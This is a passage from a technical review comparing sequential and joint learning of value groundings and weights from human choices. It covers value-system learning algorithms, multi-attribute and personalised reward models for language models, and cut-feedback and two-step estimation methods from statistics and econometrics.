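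Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude from the 96.4% that travellers' preferences are too complex for a weighted sum of simple values. The network may instead have partly memorised the data. It had roughly 2,700 adjustable parameters for 3,492 choices, every traveller saw different trips, and the researchers don't describe setting any choices aside for testing.

The third row is the only comparison in these papers of sequential and joint learning on equal data. Joint learning reproduced about 200 more of the 3,492 choices, a gain of 5.7 percentage points, and both methods had perfect coherence. The joint version trained for 5,000 steps in total and the sequential version for 20,000 steps in each stage, so longer training doesn't explain the gain.

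So the overall choices supplied information that the per-value labels lacked. But the comparison doesn't show that joint learning recovers better priorities, because nobody knows the travellers' true weights and the researchers don't report the weights that sequential learning found. Some of the gain may also have come from the 28% of pairs without comfort labels. The sequential learner had to extrapolate its comfort function to those pairs, whereas the joint learner could fit its comfort function to the choices.

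Asking people which of those trips is more comfortable would show whether the joint learner had learned anything about comfort. If travellers agreed with its comfort scores, the overall choices would have supplied information missing from the grounding. If they disagreed, the scores would reflect the influence of time and cost, or of a missing value such as reliability, as far as the four features could predict that value. A sequential learner would have to account for such influences through the weights or leave the choices unexplained, and the modeller could at least tell from poor predictions that something was wrong.

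### Three groups of travellers

Dividing the travellers into groups gave more varied results. The Dunn index was highest with two groups, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues preferred three because this raised representativeness from 81.5% to 84.5%. The table compares their main result with a run in which the multipliers stayed at 0.01.

| Multipliers | Travellers in group | Time weight | Cost weight | Comfort weight |
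|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| Adjusted | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Adjusted | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Fixed | 166 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Fixed | 149 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Fixed | 73 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The group that mainly cares about time appeared only in the first run. The run with fixed multipliers had slightly higher representativeness, at 86.4%, but a modeller using it would have reported that no group cares much about time. How strictly the algorithm enforces the per-value comparisons therefore affects which groups it finds, as well as their exact weights.

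The main result has some outside support, because the groups differ in characteristics that the algorithm didn't use. The time group had a larger share of business travellers, and the cost group had incomes about 9% below average. In the cost group, 16% were travelling to shop, compared with 8% overall, but this is weak evidence because in a group of 38 it means about six shoppers instead of three.

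The modeller also partly determines the number of groups. The algorithm always used as many groups as the researchers allowed, up to twelve, although the aim of conciseness should have favoured fewer. They explain that the assignment step depends only on how well each agent's choices fit, and so favours representativeness.

### Asking new questions while learning to act

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* extends the method to decisions that unfold over time. The new algorithm, SVSL-P, keeps asking agents questions as it learns to act. (SVSL, the version without new questions, is essentially the 2025 method.) SVSL-P works as follows:

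1. Run SVSL on a fixed set of comparisons until representativeness and the coherence of every value reach 0.85.
2. Act in the environment with the current policies and store the resulting trajectories.
3. At regular intervals, choose pairs of stored trajectories and ask a random selection of agents about them. Each agent says which trajectory better promotes each value and which it prefers overall.
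4. Use the answers to update the assignment, the grounding, the weights and the multipliers.
5. Train the policies on the updated rewards, and return to step 2.

A single network represents all the policies. It takes a set of weights as an extra input, so the learner can get the best behaviour for any group without training a separate network for each one.

The updates differ from the 2025 version in a few details. Only the multiplier of the value furthest below its best coherence can rise, and that best level is a running average, so that one lucky batch of comparisons doesn't set a level that later batches can't reach. The researchers also replace labels of 0 and 1 with 0.1 and 0.9. Like a regularisation penalty, this stops the gaps between scores from growing without limit but sets the scale of the scores by convention. For any single pair, the loss is now lowest when the winner's score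 is 2.2 higher than the loser's.

The algorithm uses far more feedback than people could provide. In the Firefighters experiment, every 500 steps for 200,000 steps, it asked each of 11 agents from a simulated society of 15 to judge 300 pairs. That comes to 1.3 million judged pairs, with three answers each. At half a minute per answer, a person in the place of one agent would need about 2,200 hours. The researchers say that real applications will need fewer questions.

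They describe their feedback as less demanding than that of Mu and colleagues, whose method they call PbMORL. Each question is less demanding, because an agent only has to report its own preferences and its own understanding of each value, without having to imagine having someone else's weights. But the number of questions was similar.

### Results in two simulated societies

The researchers compared SVSL, PbMORL and SVSL-P in Firefighters and in a driving task, where a car has to reach its destination (achievement) while respecting pedestrians (safety) and avoiding bumpy ground (comfort). The Firefighters society had five sets of weights with three agents each, and the driving society had 14 sets with two agents each. They used half of the original comparisons for training and half for testing, and the figures are averages over ten runs.

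| Environment and measure | SVSL | PbMORL | SVSL-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters: representativeness | 0.915 | 0.922 | 0.968 |
| Coherence, professionalism | 0.860 | 0.863 | 0.967 |
| Coherence, proximity | 0.858 | 0.920 | 0.951 |
| Driving: representativeness | 0.771 | 0.890 | 0.908 |
| Coherence, achievement | 0.775 | 0.884 | 0.886 |
| Coherence, safety | 0.682 | 0.750 | 0.883 |
| Coherence, comfort | 0.628 | 0.649 | 0.748 |

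SVSL-P did best on every row. The driving results also show that a model can predict choices well with a poor grounding. PbMORL and SVSL-P differed by less than two percentage points in representativeness, but by more than 13 in the coherence of safety. PbMORL predicted 89% of the overall choices correctly but got a quarter of the safety comparisons wrong. A modeller who checked only the choices would consider the two methods almost equally good, and might then use PbMORL's safety score to tell people which route is safer.

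The questions used in PbMORL may account for part of this gap. A question under stated weights tests safety alone only if safety has all the weight. If the weights are drawn uniformly at random, as Mu and colleagues assume, safety has more than 90% of the weight in only one question in ten when there are two values, as in Firefighters, and one in a hundred when there are three. Most answers therefore depend on several values, so the learner gets little direct evidence about any one of them.

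SVSL-P itself got about a quarter of the comfort comparisons wrong, despite the enormous number of answers it received.

The Firefighters results show another way that good predictions can mislead. SVSL reproduced 91.5% of the test choices, but its policies were useless, with a hypervolume of zero. Hypervolume measures the quality of a set of policies and grows as they achieve better combinations of the two values. Policies trained on the true rewards scored 40.5, those of SVSL-P 39.0 and those of PbMORL 35.4. The agents' comparisons mostly covered sensible behaviour, and the learned rewards apparently gave high scores to behaviour that the comparisons didn't cover. The new questions in SVSL-P address this problem because they concern whatever the current policies do.

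### What the comparisons don't isolate

These results can't show whether learning the grounding and the weights together is better than learning them one after the other, because no method in the 2026 experiments fixed the grounding first and then inferred the weights. SVSL and SVSL-P use the same kind of joint update, but SVSL had only 100 training pairs per agent, while SVSL-P received new answers throughout training. SVSL-P's advantage could come from more data, the choice of trajectories, or both.

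PbMORL differs from SVSL-P in even more ways. It uses different questions, doesn't prioritize coherence, and learns a reward for each value without inferring anyone's weights. To group the agents, the researchers had to spread candidate weights evenly over the possible range and match each agent to the best candidate. PbMORL also started without the fixed set of comparisons, so the researchers gave it 250,000 steps instead of 200,000 to compensate.

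The researchers also don't report how far the learned weights were from the true ones, although they knew the true weights in both societies. The number of groups gives only a hint. In Firefighters, SVSL-P found four groups in 80% of runs and the correct five in the rest. In the driving task, it found between four and six groups where there were 14 different sets of weights, so many agents must have received weights that weren't their own. The researchers suspect that different weights often lead to nearly the same preferences in these environments, and they sometimes found two groups with different weights whose policies behaved identically. The same ambiguity appeared in Roadworld with an almost perfect grounding, and joint learning doesn't remove it.

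Researchers could use the existing simulations to test whether sequential or joint learning infers weights more accurately. They could give both learners the same per-value comparisons and overall choices from the Firefighters society, train them until they stop improving, and compare the inferred weights with the true ones. They could then repeat this with fewer per-value comparisons, with two correlated values, or with some agents more consistent than others. The Swiss study suggests that joint learning would predict the choices better, but it is unknown whether its weights would also be closer to the true ones.

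## The same two stages in reward models for language models

Developers of language models train reward models on people's judgements of responses, and they have far more of this data than the 20,000 comparisons in Firefighters. A reward model scores a possible response to a user's prompt. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model to fit a single score to people's choices between pairs of responses. The score combines everything the judges care about, so it doesn't show whether a response scored well because it was accurate or because it was long. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a model that replaces the single score with two stages much like those in value system learning.

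### Attribute scores first, weights second

ArmoRM scores each response on 19 named attributes, such as helpfulness, truthfulness, safety and verbosity. These scores are its grounding. Wang and colleagues trained it as follows:

1. Feed each prompt and response into Llama-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that other researchers had already turned into a standard reward model, and store the numbers in its last layer.
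2. For each attribute, find the weighted sum of these numbers that best fits the ratings that judges gave, by least squares.
3. Freeze everything learned so far.
4. Train a small network, called the gate, that reads only the prompt and produces 19 non-negative weights that sum to one. Adjust it until the weighted totals reproduce people's choices between pairs of responses as well as possible.

ArmoRM's first stage used eight datasets with about 585,000 rated examples in total, and its second used ten datasets with about a million pairs. Human annotators rated some of the responses, but GPT-4 rated the largest set, so ArmoRM's honesty scores partly reflect GPT-4's judgments.

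Wang and colleagues used ratings because they preserve how much better one response is than another, which comparisons discard. But the datasets used different scales, such as 0 to 4 and 1 to 10, and the researchers rescaled them all to 0 to 1, so the attributes share a scale only by convention.

Because the weights must sum to one, the model also learns a number β that multiplies the total before it enters the Bradley-Terry formula. This separates the judges' consistency from their priorities. β also compensates for ArmoRM's narrow range of scores. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) found that ArmoRM's scores for better and worse responses typically differed by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 4 to 10 for a standard reward model of the same size. β starts at 100, which would increase ArmoRM's differences to between 2 and 10. β can correct a scaling error that all the attributes share, but not one that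 affects only some of them.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better of two responses. The standard reward model it was built on scored 83.6, GPT-4 Turbo acting as a judge scored 84.2, and a reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. Most of ArmoRM's gain came from reasoning and difficult chat questions, while its score on ordinary chat fell from 99.4 to 96.9. Wang and colleagues don't report results with fixed weights in place of the gate's prompt-dependent ones, so the improvement could come from the attribute ratings, the additional preference data or the gate.

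### Taking length out of the scores

Most of ArmoRM's attribute scores were highly correlated with its verbosity score. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that judges favour long responses whatever they are rating. If so, the helpfulness score partly measures length, which is a mixing error. The gate can't remove it, because that would require a negative weight on verbosity. The researchers therefore corrected the scores before training the gate:

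r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ × r_verbosity,

where rᵢ is the score for attribute i. They chose each λᵢ so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity across a large reference dataset.

Suppose a long response scores 0.80 for helpfulness and 0.70 for verbosity, while a shorter one scores 0.75 and 0.50. If λ is 0.4, their corrected helpfulness scores are 0.52 and 0.55, so the shorter response ranks higher after the correction.

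Without the correction, the gate's other weights would shift to compensate. Suppose judges care equally about helpfulness and truthfulness and not at all about length. The helpfulness score contains 0.5 times length, and the truthfulness score contains 0.1 times length. The three underlying quantities are uncorrelated and have equal variances. In the linear approximation, the inferred weights are 0.44 for helpfulness and 0.56 for truthfulness, and helpfulness gets the lower weight only because its score is more contaminated by length.

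But the repair relies on the strong assumption that a correct helpfulness score would have no correlation with length. Longer responses may be more helpful on average, for example because they include a necessary step. Suppose true helpfulness has a correlation of 0.3 with length, and judges' bias adds another 0.4 times length to the score. If true helpfulness and length have equal variances, removing all correlation means subtracting 0.7 times length, although only 0.4 times length was bias. The corrected score is then true helpfulness minus 0.3 times length, so it penalises the longer of two equally helpful responses, which is a smaller error than the original mixing error and in the opposite direction.

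A modeller could find out how much of the correlation is bias by asking judges to compare long and short responses with the same content. The result might vary with the type of prompt, since extra length may help in an explanation of a proof but not in an answer to a yes-or-no question. ArmoRM uses the same λ for both.

Wang and colleagues don't compare the gate's weights with and without the correction, or test how other errors in the attribute scores affect the weights. Researchers could test the effect of such errors by blending one score into another, as proposed for Firefighters. This would take little compute because they would only have to retrain the gate, which needs a single graphics card and stored features.

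### What prompt-dependent weights mean

The gate lets priorities vary with the situation. Safety should count heavily when a prompt could easily lead to a dangerous response, but it hardly matters for a maths problem. This resembles the context-dependent weights that Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt proposed for individual agents, except that ArmoRM learns one set of weights per prompt for everybody. These weights reflect the combined judgements in ten datasets, so they may not match any one person's priorities.

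Random error in a score lowers its inferred weight, so the gate's weights may also reflect how reliable the scores are. If the truthfulness score is accurate for history questions but close to random for code, someone reading the weights could wrongly conclude that programmers care less about truth than historians do.

Some of ArmoRM's attributes also overlap. Two datasets include helpfulness ratings, and Wang and colleagues kept both sets because different judges had produced them using different rules. If the two scores are nearly the same, their combined weight is easier to interpret than either weight alone, as with sustainability and efficiency in Roadworld.

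Later developers have trained reward models in the same order in specialised fields. *Mecellem Models* (2026) describes a reward model for Turkish legal text that first learns five dimensions of legal quality from labelled scores, then learns a gate from pairs of responses. For each prompt, the gate gives weight only to the most relevant dimensions, which makes the weights easier to read. But a weight of zero may only mean that a dimension fell just short of selection.

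### Learning components and personal weights together

Most work on adapting language models to individual users doesn't use the attribute ratings. The learner has to find both a set of shared scores, or components, and each user's weights on them from only the users' choices between responses. A user's total for a response is a weighted sum like the driver's, but the components have no names when training begins.

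Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) call their version PReF in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. It starts from a table of choices, with one row per user and one column per pair of responses, and uses a standard matrix method to find a few patterns that account for most of the variation. These patterns give starting values for the components and weights, which the learner then adjusts together to fit the choices. Without these starting values, the results varied much more between training runs.

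For a new user, PReF keeps the components fixed and learns only the weights. It chooses each question so that the weights still compatible with the user's earlier answers give predictions that differ as much as possible. With 15 such questions, it did as well as with more than 40 chosen at random.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 84 simulated users, each with two preferences, such as for short or formal responses. The component model had only half a billion parameters. PReF reached 77% after 5 answers from a new user, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20. A competing method that summarises a user's answers with a neural network reached 78%, 80% and 80% after the same numbers of answers. The paper describes these figures in one place as a measure of how well the scores separate preferred from rejected responses, and in another as the share of comparisons that the personalised responses won.

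*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) is simpler. It takes the stored features of a reward model with 8 billion parameters and learns several weighted sums of them as components, along with non-negative weights for each user that sum to one. The tests used three datasets. PersonalLLM consists of simulated users, each defined by weights on ten existing reward models. TL;DR contains paid workers' choices between summaries, and PRISM contains choices that 1,500 people from 75 countries made in conversations with language models. For each new user, LoRe had 9 comparisons in PersonalLLM, 50 in TL;DR and about 4 in PRISM.

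Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) reran LoRe alongside their own method, VRF, in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. They trained an entire 0.6-billion-parameter model instead of using the fixed features of a larger one. The table gives the share of new users' choices that each method predicted correctly. The PersonalLLM figures are for the most diverse users, and the TL;DR figures are for 150 training examples per worker.

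| Data | Results from | One score for everybody | LoRe | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | Bose and colleagues | 86.4% | 93.3% | not tested |
| PersonalLLM | Lee and colleagues | 90.5% | 88.6% | 95.1% |
| TL;DR | Bose and colleagues | 64.3% | 66.7% | not tested |
| TL;DR | Lee and colleagues | 60.4% | 61.0% | 62.4% |
| PRISM | Bose and colleagues | 61.0% | 71.0% | not tested |
| PRISM | Lee and colleagues | 60.2% | 59.7% | 61.6% |

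LoRe's ten-point advantage on PRISM disappeared in the rerun. The different models could explain some of this, but the original figures also have a more basic problem. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) found that LoRe's published code stored each preferred response as plain text but each rejected response as a list. This put brackets and quotation marks around the rejected responses, so a model could recognise them without learning anything about the user. When Eldagla and colleagues fixed this, accuracy in their runs fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model LoRe started from. They report that private correspondence with LoRe's developers indicates that the bug affected the published accuracies. The 98% isn't one of those published figures, so the drop to 59% doesn't show how far off each of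 them was.

VRF is designed to make better use of a few answers. It represents each user by a range of possible preferences, which narrows as the user answers more questions, and gives uncertain estimates less influence during training. On PRISM, it correctly predicted 61.8% of choices, averaged over old and new users, compared with 60.1% for a model that scores each response the same way for everyone. When Lee and colleagues removed the adjustment for uncertainty from the training loss, accuracy fell to 58.2%.

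*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the shortage of data by learning good starting weights. During training, the method adjusts the weights to fit a few of a user's choices, tests them on the same user's other choices, and changes both the starting weights and the components so that the next adjustment will work better. It emphasizes users whose choices it predicts badly. A new user's weights therefore start near values that suit many people, which should help prediction. But after only a few answers, the inferred weights may reflect other users more than this one.

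### Whether personal weights add anything

A method that learns components and personal weights could predict better than the original reward model just because its components suit the average user. To separate this shared benefit from the benefit of personal weights, Eldagla and colleagues write each user's weights as the population's weights plus a personal deviation, then measure how much accuracy changes when they set every deviation to zero.

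On Community Alignment, a dataset of real people's choices between responses, they used 200 users with a median of 225 pairs each. Their model predicted about 67% of new choices, compared with 64% for the original reward model and 61% for LoRe. Removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the result was the same for users with at least 200 pairs. For 60 new users, the population's weights alone predicted 66.6% of choices. Adapting the weights to each user lowered this to 65.4% with 5 comparisons and 66.1% with 50.

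The method can find personal differences when they are large. Eldagla and colleagues created 60 simulated users who often disagreed about the same responses. A single score for all of them predicted 52% of choices, whereas personal scores predicted 91%. They also added artificial preferences to the PRISM data, dividing users into two groups with opposite tastes. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with 15 pairs per user, so there would have been enough data to reveal differences of that kind and size. The researchers acknowledge that real people's differences may be weaker, or of a kind their model can't represent.

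Allowing negative weights also helped with the simulated users. With one component, LoRe was at chance, because non-negative weights can't represent a user who dislikes what another likes. Eldagla and colleagues' method, which allows negative weights, was 89% accurate. LoRe needed two components, one the opposite of the other, to do equally well. A modeller who allows only non-negative weights may therefore find two components when people are only disagreeing about one.

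PReF provides the best evidence for personalisation with real people. Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers, who each made 15 choices from which PReF learned their weights. In 15 further comparisons per person, the volunteers preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's standard ones 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This doesn't show that the volunteers needed different weights. If nearly all of them preferred shorter responses, for example, one set of weights could have worked as well for everybody. Showing each volunteer some responses adapted to another volunteer would have tested this.

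On present evidence, the personal weights learned from PRISM or Community Alignment shouldn't be interpreted as differences in people's priorities. If removing the differences between users' weights doesn't make predictions worse, there is little reason in the data to believe those differences are real.

Even when personal scores predict well, they may not identify the person. In further simulations, Eldagla and colleagues compared each user's learned score with the true scores of all the users. For about half the users, the learned score was closest to someone else's true score.

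### Whether the components have names

ArmoRM's attributes have names before training starts, and ratings tie each score to its named attribute. Shenfeld and colleagues named PReF's components after training by giving GPT-4 the responses that scored highest and lowest on each component and asking it for a label. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which are close to some of the preferences built into the simulated users.

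This is encouraging, but the simulated users' preferences were few, distinct and easy to describe. With real users, nobody has a list of the true preferences to check the labels against. Overall choices also don't determine how the components are mixed. Eldagla and colleagues point out that the components in their model can be mixed to make one look arbitrarily similar to any named concept, so they interpret only complete scores, such as the population's.

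Labels based on a direction in a model's features can be unstable too. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted their model separately to two halves of a sample of 941 users, the two population scores ranked responses very similarly, with a correlation of 0.92. But the feature directions that defined those scores had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A different sample of users could therefore change the label while hardly changing the predictions.

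The names can depend on which language model is used to assign them. To represent a concept such as confidence, Eldagla and colleagues had a language model write responses with more and less of it, then took the average difference in their features. When they repeated this with a second language model, the direction for creativity was nearly the same, with a similarity of 0.95. For repetition the similarity was −0.25, so the two directions were partly opposite, although both sets of examples looked correct. The population score's similarity to the named concepts was at most 0.08, far too low to justify naming it after any of them.

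Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Routing Weights* that the weights a gate gives a component on different prompts don't show how the component judges responses. A component that is active mainly on medical questions might reward accuracy, caution or a reassuring tone, so naming it after those prompts wouldn't show what it rewards. They propose examining the pairs in which the component contributes most to the difference between the preferred and the rejected response, which at least bases the name on the component's judgements.

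## Choosing between separate and joint learning

Researchers in other fields have compared separate and joint estimation for decades. Transport economists, who estimate people's attitudes and how those attitudes affect travel choices, have come to prefer joint estimation. Statisticians who build large models out of smaller ones often estimate the parts separately, because in joint estimation a mistake in one part can distort the estimates of the others. The two groups are responding to different problems, and a modeller of values can face both.

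### Attitudes behind travel choices

A hybrid choice model explains choices partly by attitudes that nobody can observe directly. *Estimating hybrid choice models with Biogeme* (Bierlaire, Ben-Akiva and Walker, 2026) gives an example in which the attitude is how car-centred a person is, using data on how 889 people in Switzerland travelled. One set of equations predicts this attitude from characteristics such as education. Another links it to people's responses to nine survey statements, for example that fuel prices should rise to reduce congestion. A third adds the attitude, multiplied by a weight, to the appeal of going by car.

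The survey responses correspond to per-value comparisons, and the weight on the attitude to a value's weight. An attitude belongs to a person and an alignment score to an entity, but in both cases choices depend on something the modeller knows only roughly.

The simplest method is to put a single best estimate into the choice model as if it were exact. This can bias the weights even when the estimate is right on average. Suppose a driver chooses between pairs of routes that are identical except possibly in comfort. In half the pairs one route is 2 units more comfortable, and in the other half the routes are equally comfortable. The modeller can't tell which pairs are which, so she enters the average difference of 1 for all of them. If the driver's true coefficient on comfort is 2, he takes the supposedly more comfortable route 98% of the time in the first half and 50% in the second, or 74%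 overall. To match that share with a difference of 1, the modeller would estimate a coefficient of 1.05.

The averaged lead distorts the weights here because choice probabilities level off near 100%, so the pairs with a lead of 2 can't make up for the pairs with none. It would do no harm in a linear regression. If the modeller measured efficiency exactly, and the driver's coefficient on it was also 2 in pairs that differed only in efficiency, the driver's estimated weights would be 0.66 for efficiency and 0.34 for comfort instead of equal. When every choice involves both values, the hidden variation shrinks both coefficients by similar amounts, so their ratio is distorted less. *Accounting for stochastic variables in discrete choice models* (Diaz, Cantillo and colleagues, 2013) expresses this shrinkage as extra variance in the random part of the choice.

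Integrating over the uncertainty removes the bias if the modeller has the right distribution of leads. She computes the probability of the choice for each possible lead and averages them. In the example, she averages 50% for a lead of 0 with the probability for a lead of 2, and the result is 74% only if the coefficient is 2. If she believed that the leads were 0.5 and 1.5, she would find a coefficient of 1.13, hardly better than before.

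In 2002, Ben-Akiva, Walker and colleagues estimated all the equations at once. They recommended this because the estimates are consistent (they approach the true values as the data grow) and efficient (they have as little chance error as the data allow). Estimating the equations together also uses people's choices as evidence about their attitudes. For example, someone who drives when the bus is cheaper and faster is probably car-centred, even if her survey answers suggest otherwise.

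Bierlaire and colleagues estimated their model both sequentially and simultaneously. In the sequential version, they fixed the attitude equations first but still averaged over each person's possible attitudes. The weight on the attitude was 3.80, only 1.6 times its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate). In the simultaneous version, it was 9.79, or five times its standard error. Because the weight on cost is −1, a one-unit stronger attitude makes the car as attractive as a price cut of 3.80 in the sequential version and 9.79 in the simultaneous one.

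The choices hardly changed what the attitude meant. For example, the effect of higher education on it went from −0.54 to −0.53. A more likely reason for the gap is that the second stage of the sequential version predicted each person's attitude from five background characteristics alone, while the simultaneous version also used that person's survey responses. A third version, with the attitude equations fixed but each person's responses included, would show how much of the gap comes from this.

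Bierlaire and colleagues conclude that joint estimation reveals a stronger link between attitudes and behaviour. They may be right, but nobody knows the true weight, and the joint model assumes that survey responses and choices are related only through the attitude. People who drive because there is no bus might also answer surveys in a way that justifies driving, and the joint estimate would include that as an effect of the attitude.

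Other comparisons favour joint estimation less clearly. Raveau Feliú, Álvarez Daziano and colleagues (2010), in *Sequential and Simultaneous Estimation of Hybrid Discrete Choice Models Some New Findings*, used synthetic data and data on commuters in Santiago, and describe both methods as unbiased. They still found problems when they calculated quantities such as the value of time. The value of time, like a driver's priorities, is a ratio of two coefficients, and a ratio of two unbiased estimates can itself be biased. Bahamonde-Birke and Ortúzar (2014), in *Is Sequential Estimation a Suitable Second Best for Estimation of Hybrid Choice Models?*, found that a correction removes the bias of the sequential method if the attitudes vary little compared with the random part of the choices, but may fail if they vary a lot.

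### When there are few judgements

For values, joint learning can help most when few people have judged the options. Suppose that only 20 judges say whether the highway or the city route is more sustainable. The highway's true lead is 0.8, so about 14 of them should pick it, but by chance only 11 do. (11 or fewer would pick it about 13% of the time.) The Bradley-Terry model converts 11 out of 20 into a lead of 0.20. A sequential learner then has to give the noisy driver an efficiency weight of 0.27 instead of 0.67 to explain why he takes the highway on 51.7% of trips.

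Suppose the modeller also has records of 1,000 trips by other drivers, and knows from well-judged routes elsewhere that these drivers weight the two values equally. They take the highway on 56.2% of trips, the rate expected if its sustainability lead is 0.8. A joint learner combines these trips with the judges' 20 answers. Because the trips carry much more information than the answers, it estimates the lead at 0.76 and the first driver's efficiency weight at 0.65, which is almost exactly right.

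### When choices corrupt the grounding

The other drivers' trips helped only because those drivers chose as the model assumes. Statisticians who work on modular inference study what happens when such an assumption fails. *Better together* (Jacob, Murray and colleagues, 2017) considers a model made of two parts, or modules. The first learns some unknowns from its own data. The second uses those unknowns, along with new ones, to explain a second dataset. In value learning, the first unknowns are the grounding and the new ones are the weights.

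Bayesian statisticians describe what they know about an unknown by a probability distribution, called the posterior once it takes the data into account. When they estimate both modules together, the posterior for the grounding is

p(grounding | comparisons, choices) ∝ p(grounding | comparisons) × p(choices | grounding).

The last factor, the feedback, favours groundings under which the choices are likely, whatever people's reasons for making them. Cutting feedback means leaving this factor out, so that only the per-value comparisons determine the grounding.

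Scientists generally understand what the body does to a drug better than what the drug does to the body, so they sometimes stop the second, less certain module of a drug model from changing the estimates in the first. *Optimization-centric cutting feedback for semiparametric models* (2025) lists other uses of this approach in air pollution studies, causal inference and archaeology.

Jacob and colleagues take a simple example from a 2009 paper by Liu, Bayarri and Berger. A statistician wants to estimate a quantity whose true value is 0. She has 100 good measurements and 1,000 more that are all about 1 too high, but she wrongly assumes that any bias is probably around 0.1. The good measurements alone give an estimate of 0.06. With the paper's numbers, the full model's estimate comes to about 0.52, because the many biased measurements raise it. Yet the full model predicts the biased measurements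 better than the version with feedback cut.

Another of their examples is closer to inferring weights. They simulated 1,000 people, some of whom received a treatment that had no effect. The first module estimated how likely each person was to receive the treatment, and the second used these estimates in a deliberately wrong equation to measure the treatment's effect. The two-step method and the cut version both found an effect close to zero. The full model's estimate shifted towards a negative effect, although the full model again predicted the outcomes slightly better.

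Jacob and colleagues explain that predictive accuracy is a poor guide to choosing between the two methods. With enough data, the joint model will generally predict the second dataset better than a two-step method, because it can adjust both sets of unknowns to fit that dataset. It is therefore unsurprising that joint learning predicted the Swiss travellers' choices better, and it could have done so even if those choices distorted what "comfort" meant.

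The two routes show how this could happen to a grounding. Suppose 200 judges compare them and 138 pick the highway, which gives the correct sustainability lead of 0.8. This time the other drivers have an errand in the city centre on one trip in five, and take the city route on those trips whatever their values. This lowers the highway's share of their trips to 45%. A joint learner that doesn't allow for errands fits the drop by reducing the highway's sustainability lead to 0.28. The first driver has no errands, but his inferred efficiency weight still falls to 0.37, because with a smaller sustainability lead, sustainability needs more weight to account for his highway trips.

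With a fixed grounding, the lead stays at 0.8 and his weight is inferred correctly. Habit, a lack of alternatives or a value missing from the list could distort the joint grounding in the same way. But fixing the grounding only prevents distortion of the values' meanings, and the errands would still distort the weights inferred for the other drivers.

### Passing uncertainty forward but not back

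Fixing one grounding has the drawback that the second stage treats it as certain. The cut posterior avoids this. *Neural Variational Cut Posteriors without Upstream Data* (2025) gives a formula that, applied to values, becomes

p_cut(grounding, weights) = p(weights | grounding, choices) × p(grounding | comparisons).

The modeller learns many plausible groundings from the per-value comparisons, fits the weights separately under each one, and reports how much the weights vary. Suppose the estimated sustainability lead is 0.8 but comes from only 20 judges, so its standard error is 0.48. Leads one standard error below and above the estimate imply efficiency weights of 0.41 and 0.77 for the noisy driver. The modeller would report that range instead of a single 0.67, and the driver's choices would not influence what "sustainability" means.

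This reflects the uncertainty more fully, but it doesn't correct the bias from random errors in the scores. In the earlier linear example, such errors lowered the sustainability coefficient from 0.5 to 0.4. If the modeller draws plausible true scores using only the per-value evidence and refits, the average coefficient is still 0.4, because each draw contains fresh errors unrelated to the choices. Jacob and colleagues found a similar pattern in data on papillomavirus infection and cervical cancer in 13 countries. The cut and two-step estimates of the link between infection and cancer were similar, but the cut estimate was more spread out.

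To reduce the bias as well, the modeller can keep the alignment functions fixed and average choice probabilities over the likely errors in particular scores, as in the comfort example. In the linear example, the modeller can more simply multiply every learned difference by 0.8 before the regression, because four-fifths of the variance in the learned sustainability score is real. This restores the coefficient to 0.5.

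One can also let the choices influence the grounding a little. *Bayesian Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals* (2026) describes a way to do this called semi-modular inference, which Carmona and Nicholls introduced in 2020. Its setting γ runs from 0, which cuts the feedback, to 1, which gives the ordinary joint posterior. One simple way to apply the idea is to multiply the choices' contribution to the log-likelihood of the grounding by γ. The table gives the first driver's inferred efficiency weight in the two cases above, where the correct weight is 0.67.

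| How the grounding uses other drivers' trips | 20 judges, no errands | 200 judges, errands |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (γ = 0) | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| At a tenth of their full influence (γ = 0.1) | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Fully (γ = 1) | 0.65 | 0.37 |

The middle row is never the best, but it avoids both large errors. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) describes cutting feedback as a trade-off between bias and variance. In the table, chance variation among a few judges affects the fixed grounding, and bias in the choices affects the joint grounding. *Optimization-centric cutting feedback for semiparametric models* reports that partial cuts work best when a model is only mildly wrong.

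The multipliers on per-value errors in the 2025 algorithm by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do a similar job. If a modeller doesn't know how wrong the choice model is, they shouldn't pick such a setting by how well it predicts choices, because that favours full influence. Jacob and colleagues propose a better rule, which is to choose the version of the first module that best predicts that module's own data, then choose among the second-stage methods that leave it unchanged. For values, that means picking the grounding that best predicts new per-value comparisons.

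Their rule assumes that the first module gives the unknowns their intended meaning. They point out that a quantity can mean different things in the two modules, and that treating the two meanings as the same is an assumption. For example, what judges mean by "sustainable" might differ from whatever makes drivers choose a sustainable route.

### Honest standard errors for two-step estimates

Economists have a way to account for first-stage uncertainty that takes less computation than joint estimation. *Estimation and Inference in Two-Step Econometric Models* (Murphy and Topel, 1985) gives a correction for standard errors when a second-stage variable is itself an estimate. Without this correction, second-stage tests are wrong even in large samples. It can also be used where joint estimation is inappropriate or too difficult to compute.

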